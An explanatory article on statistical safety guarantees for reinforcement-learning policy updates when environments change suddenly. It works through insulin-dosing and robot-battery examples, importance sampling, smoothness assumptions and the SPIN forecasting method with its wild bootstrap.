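# When reinforcement learning environments change suddenly: jumps, regime switches and the limits of safety guarantees that assume smooth change

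## Policy performance over time and what a safety guarantee promises

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Researchers have applied it to diabetes care, sepsis treatment and bidding for online advertisements. A newly learned way of making decisions, called a policy, can turn out worse than the one already in use and harm a patient or a business. Some researchers therefore attach a statistical guarantee to each update that, with a chosen probability, the new policy will do no worse than the old one. Most such guarantees assume that the program's environment stays the same, though a few allow it to change smoothly. Sudden changes, such as a patient falling ill overnight or a robot damaging an arm, are harder to handle, and they are common enough.

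### Insulin dosing as a decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action) and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to take it. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (Deng, Arao and colleagues, 2026) models insulin dosing as an MDP. The state is the last five glucose readings, and the action is the rate at which a pump infuses insulin. When glucose $G$ is between 80 and 180 mg/dl, the reward is $-((G-120)/120)^2$, which is zero at the target of 120. Outside that range the reward is a flat −10, a penalty forty times as large as the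 0.25 given at 180.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, built theirs on the sum that people with diabetes learn to do before a meal:

$$\text{injection} = \frac{\text{current glucose} - \text{target glucose}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

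$CF$ and $CR$ are two numbers that have to suit the patient's body, and changing the policy means changing them. With the illustrative values $CF = 30$ and $CR = 10$, someone at 180 who aims for 120 and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate injects 2 + 6 = 8 units.

An episode is one complete run of the task. In the diabetes simulator that Chandak and colleagues used, it is one day of 1,440 one-minute steps. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

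$$G = R^0 + \gamma R^1 + \gamma^2 R^2 + \dots$$

Here the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If each step lasted one minute, the last reward of the day would count for about half a millionth of its undiscounted value, so any dosing problem in which the evening matters needs a $\gamma$ much closer to 1.

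(Real dosing is messier than an MDP. Glucose sensors are noisy, and the program usually cannot see insulin levels, diet or exercise, which is why *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* treats the problem as a partially observable process. Much of the theory below survives if one reads "observation" for "state".)

### When the process itself changes

The same glucose reading and insulin dose do not always lead to the same glucose level an hour later. According to *A Nutritional Approach to Optimizing Pump Therapy in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, pump users typically raise their background insulin by 10 to 50% for some hours during a fever or other acute illness, but may need to cut it by 20 to 50% during a stomach illness. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes rapid shifts in glucose and insulin sensitivity as the challenge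 for any automated insulin system, and gives infection and a blocked infusion site as causes.

Chandak and colleagues represent a non-stationary environment as a sequence of MDPs, $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, one for each episode. The states, actions, discount factor and distribution of starting states stay fixed. The transition function and rewards may change between episodes but not within one, so if each episode lasts a day, a fever that begins at noon has to be modeled as starting at midnight. They also assume that the changes come from outside, so past actions don't influence which MDP comes next. That seems fair for a robot whose battery ages with time rather than use, but it is more doubtful for a patient whose insulin sensitivity responds to months of dosing.

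A changing process can be described as a larger, fixed process with a hidden part, which might avoid the need for a new concept but does not make prediction any easier. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, mention this reformulation, which combines every variant of the problem into one large process and treats the whole history as a single, never-ending episode. The learner then has only one unfinished episode to learn from and must forecast a stretch of it that nobody has seen.

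The performance of a policy $\pi$ in episode $i$, written $\rho(\pi, i)$, is its expected return in that episode. The expectation averages over the day's randomness in doses and in the body's response, and over any randomness in which $M_i$ occurs. We observe only a single sampled return from each episode, not the expectation, so a very low return on one day may be bad luck even if the policy's performance has not changed.

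A policy's performance series is the sequence of its performances over time, $\rho(\pi,1), \rho(\pi,2), \dots$. An illness that doubles insulin needs might sharply lower the performance of a policy that gives small doses but barely affect one that gives large doses, so whether "the environment jumped" depends on the policy.

### What another policy would have earned

Only one policy runs on any given day, so comparing it with a proposed replacement requires estimating the returns the replacement would have produced on the same days. The usual method is importance sampling, which reweights the running policy's returns according to how likely the replacement was to make the same choices.

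Suppose a day holds a single decision, a small dose or a large one, and each dose always produces the same return.

| | Small dose | Large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Return | 1 | 2 |
| Weight (new ÷ old) | 0.22 | 8 |
| Weighted return | 0.22 | 16 |

The old policy's performance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the new policy's would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Over days on which the old policy ran, the weighted returns average 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.8, so the estimate is right on average even though nobody ran the new policy.

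The estimate is right only on average. Each day yields either 0.22 or 16, neither of which is near the average of 1.8. In a run of ten days, there is a 35% chance that the old policy never gives a large dose. The estimate for the new policy is then 0.22, a fifth of what the old policy earns, even though the new one is better. One day's estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.7, compared with 0.4 for a day of running the new policy directly, so matching the precision of a direct trial takes about 140 times as many days.

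With several decisions per episode the weights multiply. Two choices with a weight of 8 make 64, and three make 512. Chandak and colleagues use a version that trims the damage a little, known as per-decision importance sampling:

$$\hat\rho(\pi, i) = \sum_{t} \left( \prod_{l=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(A_i^l \mid S_i^l)}{\beta_i(A_i^l \mid S_i^l)} \right) \gamma^t R_i^t$$

$\beta_i$ is the policy that ran in episode $i$, and $S_i^l$ and $A_i^l$ are the state and action at step $l$. Each reward is multiplied only by the weights of decisions made up to that point, since later decisions cannot have affected it.

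Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how bad the noise can get even in short episodes. They took a 20-step version of the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and computed 100,000 estimates with ordinary importance sampling. The mean was 0.191. The largest single estimate was around 316, and the largest possible one about $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion. A textbook confidence bound that depends on the largest possible value (the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality) gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot go below zero. Their own inequality, which clips the extreme estimates, gave a usable 0.154. Longer episodes are worse: under some assumptions the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, as *Low Variance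 Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) points out. A day of 1,440 separately randomised doses would be hopeless for the plain method unless the two policies agreed almost everywhere. (Where they agree exactly the ratio is 1, which adds no noise.)

The method also requires the old policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state, because the data contain no outcomes for a dose that nobody tried. In medicine, that means deliberately randomising treatment, if only slightly. Someone must also have recorded the probabilities at the time. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating them afterwards can bias the results and lead to more violations of the guarantee.

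If the environment is fixed, averaging over more days removes most of this noise. But when the environment changes, day 212 happens only once, under its own $M_{212}$, and produces one estimate of 0.22 or 16. Reducing the noise then requires pooling different days, which requires some assumption about how they are related.

### The guarantee in symbols and in words

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the data from episodes 1 to $k$, and let $\mathrm{alg}(\mathcal{D})$ be the policy that an algorithm returns after processing it. Let $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ be the safe policy, the existing one that a replacement has to match (a doctor's initial prescription, say). Chandak and colleagues ask for

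$$\Pr\big(\rho(\mathrm{alg}(\mathcal{D}), k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi^{\text{safe}}, k+\delta)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the policy the algorithm returns will perform no worse than the safe policy in the future episode $k+\delta$. The user picks $\alpha$, which is 0.05 in the paper's experiments. The probability refers to the whole procedure, including data collection. If the procedure were repeated many times with $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the runs would return a policy that performs worse than the safe one in that episode.

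Earlier guarantees did not specify an episode. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a performance floor and a limit on the probability of returning a policy below it. They acknowledged that this assumes the future resembles the past, and noted that advertising firms commonly retrain their policies every day because the resemblance is imperfect. Guarantees that assume a fixed environment are still in use. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem for one true MDP and adds a slack term, which allows the new policy to perform worse than the old one by a stated margin. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the existing policy wherever it lacks confidence in a new choice, and it kept its error rate at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. Chandak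 and colleagues added $k+\delta$ to both sides of the comparison, because the safe policy's future performance is also unknown and can change.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. It only compares the new policy with the safe policy. If an infection lowers the safe policy's performance from −40 to −900 and the new policy scores −890, the guarantee holds, even though the patient is in serious trouble under either. It also concerns expected return, so its value depends on how well the reward reflects harm to the patient. Under the reward that Deng and colleagues chose, a glucose level of 190 receives the same −10 as a level of 40, although they note that a dangerous low can lead to coma immediately. A policy that swaps twenty mildly high readings for fifteen dangerously low ones therefore counts as an improvement by this measure.

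The limit $\alpha$ also applies to each update separately. If twenty updates each had the full 5% chance of being bad that the limit allows, independently of one another, the chance of at least one bad update would be 64%.

### Why some assumption about change is unavoidable

As Chandak and colleagues point out, an algorithm can trivially satisfy the guarantee by always returning $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, because it then ties with the safe policy in any environment. Such an algorithm is useless because it never replaces the safe policy. But if the environment may change arbitrarily, an algorithm can replace the safe policy and still satisfy the guarantee only if the replacements are so rare that they fit within the permitted 5%.

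Suppose the old policy in the two-dose example is the safe one, and the history is a million days long, so noise is no longer an issue. On every one of those days, the new policy would have earned 1.8 and the safe policy 1.1. Tomorrow, the doses might work as before, or the patient's insulin needs might have collapsed, so that a large dose earns 0 instead of 2. In the second case, the new policy earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, while the safe one earns 0.9. The algorithm has only past data, which is identical in both cases, so it must return the new policy equally often in both. Every such return is a failure in the second case, so the algorithm breaks the guarantee if it returns the new policy more than 5% of the time.

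This argument does not depend on the particular numbers. For any new policy that behaves differently from the safe one, we can construct a tomorrow in which the new policy performs worse. Collecting more than a million days of data would not rule this out. As Chandak and colleagues point out, without some restriction on change, a policy's future performance could fall anywhere between the worst and best possible outcomes, whatever the first $k$ episodes contained.

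Every guarantee that permits a real update assumes something about how the future may differ from the past. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh assumed that it does not differ. Chandak and colleagues, who call their method SPIN, assumed that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, and they list jumps among the cases their method does not cover.

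## What "smooth change" means

Researchers often sort changing environments into two kinds. *DARLING* (2026), a paper on learning in such environments, calls them "drifting", where the MDP evolves gradually, and "abrupt", where it shifts at particular moments. Proving anything about drift requires a numerical limit on it. Some researchers limit the size of each change in the environment, while others limit the sum of all the changes or the movement of a policy's performance. Of these, only the limit on the sum allows sudden jumps.

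### Limits on each change, on the total and on performance

A quantity is Lipschitz in time if it never changes faster than some fixed rate, its Lipschitz constant. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) applies this idea to MDPs. For every state and action, the reward can change by at most $L_r$ per unit of time, and the distribution of the next state by at most $L_p$.

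Their unit of time is a single decision. Chandak and colleagues wrote a version for whole episodes:

$$\|P_k(\cdot \mid s,a) - P_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1 \le \epsilon_P, \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[R_k(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}[R_{k+1}(s,a)]\big| \le \epsilon_R$$

$P_k$ gives the probabilities of the next states in episode $k$, and $R_k$ gives the reward. The double bars denote the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states and is at most 2. If a dose brings a patient's glucose into range with probability 0.90 today and 0.89 tomorrow, the probability that it ends up out of range rises by 0.01, so the distance is at least 0.02.

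A variation budget limits the sum of the changes instead. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, used one for the multi-armed bandit. This is a simplified problem without states, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. If $\mu_t^a$ is the expected reward of arm $a$ in round $t$, a budget of $V_T$ over $T$ rounds means

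$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a \big|\mu_t^a - \mu_{t+1}^a\big| \le V_T.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here, so a budget of 3 allows 300 changes of 0.01 or three changes from one end of the scale to the other. A large jump counts the same as small steps that add up to it, and no other condition rules it out. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) extends the idea to MDPs, with one budget for changes in rewards and another for changes in transitions, which are measured in L1 distance.

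Chandak and colleagues did not build SPIN on either kind of limit. They assumed that for every policy $\pi$ there are weights $w$ such that

$$\rho(\pi, M_i) = \phi(i)\,w + \xi_i.$$

Here $\phi(i)$ is a list of $d$ known functions of the episode number, called basis functions (such as sines and cosines of various periods), and $\xi_i$ is noise that averages zero and is independent from one episode to the next. With a single constant function, the trend is a horizontal line, which amounts to assuming a stationary environment. The noise may be larger in some episodes than in others, so one unusual day need not violate the assumptions about noise. A fever that lowers performance for a week violates the independence assumption because it correlates the noise on consecutive days.

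| Assumption | What it limits | Room for a jump? | What follows for the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | Each change in transitions and rewards | No | Performance stays within a fixed distance of today's |
| Variation budget | The sum of all changes | Yes, up to the unspent budget | Nothing, if enough budget remains for a full swing |
| Smooth trend | The shape of each policy's performance series | No | Performance lies on the curve, apart from noise |

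The last column matters most for a safety guarantee, because the guarantee concerns a particular future episode. A budget means that jumps are rare over the whole run, but it doesn't rule out a jump in the next episode.

SPIN was published at NeurIPS, where a reviewer asked what the trend assumption meant for drift in transitions and rewards, and whether it was directly connected to Lipschitz smoothness. Neither assumption implies the other. A performance series that randomly moves up or down by 0.01 each day satisfies a tight Lipschitz limit but follows no fixed curve, while a steep sine wave follows a fixed curve but can break the same limit.

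### What extra smoothness is worth in bandit problems

Bandit researchers have worked out how much different degrees of smoothness help a learner. They measure this by dynamic regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with picking the best arm in each round. Besbes and colleagues proved that under a fixed variation budget, every method has dynamic regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$ on some problem. Their proof uses rewards that jump, so learners might do better if jumps are excluded.

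*Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proved the same $T^{2/3}$ limit for rewards that only ever change continuously. The unavoidable loss shrinks to order $T^{3/5}$ if the slope of the reward must itself be Lipschitz, which limits how fast the slope can change. The function $|x - \tfrac12|$ is Lipschitz but doesn't meet this condition, because its slope flips from −1 to +1 in an instant. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the condition reduces the loss from about 10,000 to 4,000, compared with 1,000 in an environment that never changes.

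A surprisingly crude method achieves this. It discards all its observations at regular intervals and starts again, without ever estimating a slope. The gain comes from the environment, because an adversary who makes the learner lose a lot in one stretch has much less room to cause losses later.

Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, extended the result to every degree of smoothness. If $\beta$ is that degree (1 for Lipschitz rewards, 2 for Lipschitz slopes, and so on), the unavoidable loss grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(2\beta+1)}$, which approaches the stationary rate of $\sqrt{T}$ as $\beta$ increases. An existing algorithm attains these rates, up to logarithms, without knowing $\beta$. Suk's version requires smoothness only in the gap between each arm and the best one, so the rewards themselves may jump as long as they jump together. This condition would suit a safety guarantee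 fairly well, because the guarantee only compares two policies, and an infection that lowers both by 50 points leaves the difference between them unchanged. But SPIN requires a smooth trend for each policy separately.

Much of this may not carry over to safety guarantees. Regret is summed over the whole run, so it can be small even if one day goes very badly. SPIN also needs a confidence interval for future performance, which it computes with a resampling method called the wild bootstrap. Suk cites a known statistical result that no confidence interval can adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness. So although a learner can benefit from smoothness without knowing its degree, computing a confidence interval requires assuming that degree in advance.

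### How small changes in transitions add up

In a bandit, a change of 0.01 in an arm's expected reward changes the performance of always picking that arm by 0.01 per round. An episode of an MDP has many steps, and a small change in the transitions can leave a policy in different states for the rest of the episode. Theorem 1 of Chandak and colleagues limits the effect. If the L1 and reward conditions above hold between all consecutive episodes, then for every policy

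$$|\rho(\pi,k) - \rho(\pi,k+\delta)| \le L\delta, \qquad L = \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_P R_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single reward.

The proof starts from the share of its time that a policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S^t = s \mid \pi, M_i)$$

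These shares add up to 1. If $r_i(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ under the policy, the policy's performance is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_i(s)\, r_i(s)$. This sum can change from one episode to the next because the rewards change or because the shares do.

Suppose only the rewards change. Each $r_i(s)$ moves by at most $\epsilon_R$, so performance moves by at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, the first term of $L$.

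If only the shares change, performance moves by at most $\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_s |d_i(s) - d_{i+1}(s)|$. At each step, the altered transitions can add up to $\epsilon_P$ to the difference in state probabilities, and earlier differences may persist. Summed with discounting, the shares differ by at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\epsilon_P$. Substituting this into the first bound gives the second term of $L$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing rewards over the steps, and the other from summing the differences in probability. For episodes $\delta$ apart, the proof adds up $\delta$ such changes.

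Take a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, no change in rewards and a transition change $\epsilon_P$ of 0.01. This moves half a percentage point of probability from some next states to others, which would be hard to notice in practice. Then

$$L = \frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.01^2} \times 0.01 = 99.$$

Returns range from −100 to 100. The theorem therefore allows performance to change by up to half that range between consecutive episodes, and by any amount within it between episodes three apart.

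The proof may give a looser bound than necessary. Chandak and colleagues call the bound tight, but their example in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)* uses a discount factor of 0, which removes the transition term from the formula and tests only the reward term.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, settle the matter. The simulation lemma is an older result about how wrong a policy's estimated value can be if the model of the environment is slightly wrong. Yesterday's MDP is a slightly wrong model of today's, so the mathematics is the same. Lobel and Parr noticed that the usual proof misplaces fresh probability at every step without end, and eventually misplaces more than there is. They tracked the overlap between the two distributions instead, which shrinks by a factor of at most $1 - \epsilon_P/2$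 per step and never falls below zero. With unchanged rewards, and after doubling their formula to cover rewards from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, performance can change by at most

$$2\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}\right).$$

| Episodes apart | Largest change under Theorem 1 | Largest change under Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 66 |
| 2 | 198 | 99 |
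| 3 | 297 | 120 |
| 10 | 990 | 166 |

So the theorem overstates the danger, but the true worst case is still a third of the range in a single episode. Lobel and Parr also constructed an environment that reaches their bound. Scaled to these rewards, it has a good state that pays 1 per step and a bad state that pays −1, with no way out of either. A policy that starts in the good state has a return of 100. If the good state then develops a leak, with a 0.5% chance per step of slipping into the bad one, the expected return drops to about 34. (*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work as evidence that tighter analysis of such gaps has little left to offer.)

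A guarantee that rests on Lipschitz transitions has to cover a trap with no exit, even though most real environments are presumably less harsh. With the numbers above, bringing $L$ down to 1 requires an $\epsilon_P$ of about 0.0001. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the condition helps only if the environment is already almost stationary, so they made their assumption directly about performance.

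### Why smoothness is a matter of degree

In continuous time, a steep slope is clearly different from a jump. But episodes are discrete, with no results between day 20 and day 21, for example, so a smooth curve can pass through any two consecutive results, however far apart they are.

It follows that every bounded series is Lipschitz for some constant, so the assumption restricts the series only if the constant is small enough. If returns lie between −100 and 100, a constant of 200 always works. Likewise, the conditions of Theorem 1 hold with $\epsilon_P = 2$ and $\epsilon_R = 2$ for every possible sequence of MDPs with rewards between −1 and 1, including one that switches to a different task every day.

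The size of a change also depends on how time is measured. Lecarpentier and Rachelson remark that a Lipschitz constant should refer to actual time, not the number of decisions. A fever that builds over six hours is gradual for a program with hourly episodes, but a jump for one with day-long episodes.

Jia and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the whole run to the interval from 0 to 1. If the reward drops by 1 between two neighboring rounds, its Lipschitz constant is then at least 100 in a run of 100 rounds and at least a million in a run of a million. A large enough constant allows the drop in any run of fixed length. The drop is ruled out only because the constant has to stay the same as the number of rounds grows.

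Basis functions raise the same difficulty. Suk points out that a polynomial can pass through any finite series of rewards, so every environment can seem perfectly smooth. Suk's upper bound does not imply that every bandit problem is as easy as a stationary one, because it also contains a factor of $\sqrt{\beta+1}$, which grows without limit as the assumed smoothness does.

A curve that fits past data perfectly can forecast badly. Suppose a policy's return is 1 on each of ten days and −1 on each of the next ten. A polynomial of degree 19 has twenty coefficients, so it can pass exactly through all twenty points, but its forecast for day 21 is then 184,755.

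Chandak and colleagues avoid this by keeping the number of basis functions $d$ fixed while the number of episodes grows. They note that the performance series must then have some global structure, such as periodicity, and suggest that users run goodness-of-fit tests before relying on this assumption. Passing such a test is little evidence for the assumption if the user keeps adding basis functions until the past data fit.

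Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the assumed model of change. Here, a jump is a change between consecutive episodes that is far larger than the model allows. Under a Lipschitz assumption, that is a step far above the stated constant. Under a smooth trend, it is a step that neither the $d$ chosen functions nor the noise can account for. A variation budget doesn't limit single steps, so only a step that exceeds the remaining budget would qualify. "Far larger" is deliberately vague, because a step that exceeds the limit by 2% breaks the assumption but usually does little harm. Chandak and colleagues give examples that are clearly jumps: physical damage to a robot, an upgrade of its sensors, or a completely new task.

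### A battery that wears out gradually

Chandak and colleagues also list cases in which they expect performance to change regularly, such as a robot whose battery capacity degrades. Whether performance does change regularly in these cases depends on the task.

Suppose a robot charges its battery fully each morning and needs 10 units of charge to reach its dock. On day $i$ the full battery holds $12 - 0.1i$ units. The robot earns 1 if it reaches the dock and −1 if it gets stranded. On day 20 the battery holds exactly 10 units, and the robot reaches the dock. On day 21 it holds 9.9, and the robot stops just short. The battery's capacity fell by 1%, about as much as on earlier days, but the policy's performance fell from the best possible value to the worst. The reward was 1 on each of the first 20 days, so the drop could not be predicted from the rewards alone.

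This is consistent with Theorem 1, which derives smooth performance from smooth change in the environment, because the theorem measures the battery's slow decline as a large change. Suppose the robot's state includes its charge, and the first step of each episode is charging. On day 20 this step leads with certainty to the state "10.0 units", and on day 21 to "9.9 units". These are different states, so the two distributions do not overlap, and their L1 distance is 2, the maximum. (Many papers use half the L1 distance, called the total variation distance, which has a maximum of 1.) By this measure, the battery changes by the maximum amount every night. With a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is 180, far more than the 1.8 by which the discounted return falls, so the theorem holds but is not useful for this robot.

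Total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. By this measure, a battery that holds 9.9 units instead of 10 is as different as one that holds none, so Lecarpentier and Rachelson chose the Wasserstein distance instead. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. For the battery, this distance is 0.1 per day, so by their definition the robot's environment changes smoothly, with $L_p = 0.1$.

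From this definition they derive a limit on how fast a policy's value can change, $(L_p + L_r)/(1-\gamma)$ per unit of time. For the robot, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards that don't change, the limit is 1 per day. The policy's value falls by 1.8 on day 21, so the battery is a counterexample. Their proof fails at the step that replaces the reward plus future value of each next state with a constant, the largest size it could have. The constant satisfies the Lipschitz condition that the Wasserstein distance requires, but the function it replaces may not, and here that function changes abruptly at 10 units.

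Other work states the missing condition explicitly. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds differences in return by the Wasserstein distance only if the reward is Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise found that a model's Lipschitz continuity is central to how large its value errors become.

Neither distance gives a useful limit for the robot. The limit from total variation is always valid, but it counts a trivial physical change as a total one. The Wasserstein distance is small when the physical change is small, but its limit is useful only if a small change in state produces a small change in value. That condition fails wherever a task has a threshold. Thresholds are fairly common; the insulin reward in the previous section, for example, drops from −0.25 to −10 at 180 mg/dl.

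Gradual change can also alter which action is best. If the robot could stay at home for a return of 0, setting out would be better up to day 20 and worse from day 21. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) describes such abrupt switches as a consequence of drift, and criticizes most theory for measuring how much an environment changes but not how it changes locally.

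Still, the example of Chandak and colleagues is reasonable for many robots, because randomness in the task can smooth out the effect of a threshold. Suppose the charge needed varies with wind and load, and is equally likely to be anything between 9 and 11 units. The robot always arrives up to day 10. After that, its chance of arriving falls by 5 percentage points a day, and its performance falls by 0.1 a day, from 1 to −1 over twenty days. Performance no longer jumps, but its slope still changes abruptly at day 10, from 0 to −0.1. A straight line fitted to the first ten days is flat, so it forecasts a performance of 1 for day 20, when the true figure is 0.

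## How a safety guarantee is built on a forecast

SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary Settings) is a procedure for deciding when to replace a safe policy in an environment that drifts. Every few episodes, it forecasts how the safe policy and a candidate will perform and puts an interval around each forecast. The candidate replaces the safe policy only if the lower bound of its interval is above the upper bound of the safe policy's. Each forecast extends past performance along a smooth curve, so the guarantee depends on how well that curve predicts future performance.

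### Fitting a trend

SPIN begins each round by running the current policy for $\delta$ episodes (2, 4, 6 or 8 in the experiments of Chandak and colleagues). It splits the new data into a training set and a test set. It uses the training set to search for a candidate policy and the test set to evaluate it, because a search through many policies tends to pick ones that look good by chance. If each of 100 useless candidates independently had a 2.5% chance of looking good, the chance that at least one did would be 92%.

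For any policy $\pi$, importance sampling gives one estimate of its performance in each of the $k$ past episodes. Let $Y$ be the column of these estimates, and let $\Phi$ be a table whose $i$-th row holds the basis functions $\phi(i)$. Least-squares regression finds the coefficients $\hat w$ for which the combined basis functions come closest to the estimates, and extending that curve gives the forecast:

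$$\hat w = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y, \qquad \hat\rho(\pi, k+\delta) = \phi(k+\delta)\,\hat w$$

The theory uses a Fourier basis, which consists of a constant and the waves $\sin(2\pi n x)$ and $\cos(2\pi n x)$ for $n$ from 1 to $d$. If $x$ is a whole episode number, all the sines are 0 and all the cosines are 1, so the episode number must be rescaled. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, which introduced the forecast, Chandak and colleagues divide it by the number of the last episode they want to forecast, and keep only the cosines. Taken literally, this puts the future episode at $x=1$, where each cosine has the same value as at $x=0$, so every forecast would equal the fitted curve's value at the start of the record. Cosines of half the frequency don't have this problem, and the experiments presumably used those. With a constant and four such cosines, the fastest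 wave completes two cycles over the whole record, so the curve could not follow a yearly pattern over a five-year record.

A straight line makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a candidate has these estimates over five episodes:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated performance | 13 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| Fitted line | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Error | +3 | −3 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
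| Random sign | + | − | − | + | − |
| Error after the sign flips | +3 | +3 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Pseudo-estimate | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

The line forecasts 20 for episode 6, which is the sum of the five estimates weighted by −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The first two weights are negative because a higher estimate in either of those episodes makes the line less steep and so lowers the forecast. Chandak and colleagues point out that a method with only positive weights can never predict that a policy which has always been worse than another, but keeps improving, will overtake it.

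### The wild bootstrap

The guarantee also requires knowing how far off the forecast of 20 may be. Ideally we would rerun the five episodes many times and see how much the forecast varied, but they happened only once. The wild bootstrap imitates such reruns. It keeps the fitted curve $\hat Y$ and the size of every error, and tosses a fair coin for each error's sign:

$$Y^* = \hat Y + \hat\xi \odot \sigma^*, \qquad \Pr(\sigma_i^* = +1) = \Pr(\sigma_i^* = -1) = \tfrac12$$

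Here $\hat\xi$ is the column of errors, $\sigma^*$ is the column of random signs, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The bottom three rows of the table show one set of tosses. Fitting a line through the pseudo-estimates gives a forecast of 18.6 instead of 20. Five errors have $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns of signs, and the resulting forecasts range from 16.8 to 23.2.

For the safety test, SPIN also allows for the fact that the errors only roughly indicate the noise. It computes a standard error for each forecast by multiplying every error by its episode's weight, squaring, adding up and taking the square root. The result is 1.61 for the original data and 0.58 for the pseudo-estimates in the table. Each pseudo-forecast then gives a t-statistic, its distance from the original forecast in units of its own standard error:

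$$t^* = \frac{18.6 - 20}{0.58} \approx -2.4$$

To get a lower limit with 97.5% confidence, SPIN takes the 97.5th percentile of $t^*$ and subtracts that many standard errors from the forecast. In this example the percentile is the largest of the 32 values, 3.99, so the lower limit is $20 - 3.99 \times 1.61 = 13.6$. The upper limit is 26.4.

Longer records have far too many sign patterns to try them all, so Chandak and colleagues sampled 500 for each safety test. The candidate search looks for the policy with the highest lower limit, and it has to recompute that limit for every policy it tries. To save time, they used 200 patterns in this search and took the limit directly from the pseudo-forecasts. In the example, this shortcut gives a limit of 16.8 instead of 13.6, so a candidate can look better in the search than in the test.

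The noise differs greatly between episodes, partly because different policies were running. Flipping the sign of an error preserves these differences, because the error stays in its own episode and keeps its size. According to the supplementary material, the other common resampling methods fail here. Drawing errors from a common pool assumes that all episodes are equally noisy, and resampling blocks of consecutive episodes assumes a stationary process. Resampling pairs of inputs and outputs assumes that the input is random, but here the input is the episode number.

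### When the candidate takes over

SPIN compares the candidate's lower limit with the safe policy's upper limit. If each is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, there is at most a 5% chance that either is wrong, which is where the $1-\alpha$ in the guarantee comes from. A candidate with a lower limit of 13.6 replaces a safe policy whose upper limit is 13, but not one whose upper limit is 14, even though its forecast is 20. (The published pseudocode halves the error rate twice, so as printed it allows each limit only 1.25%. That errs on the side of caution.)

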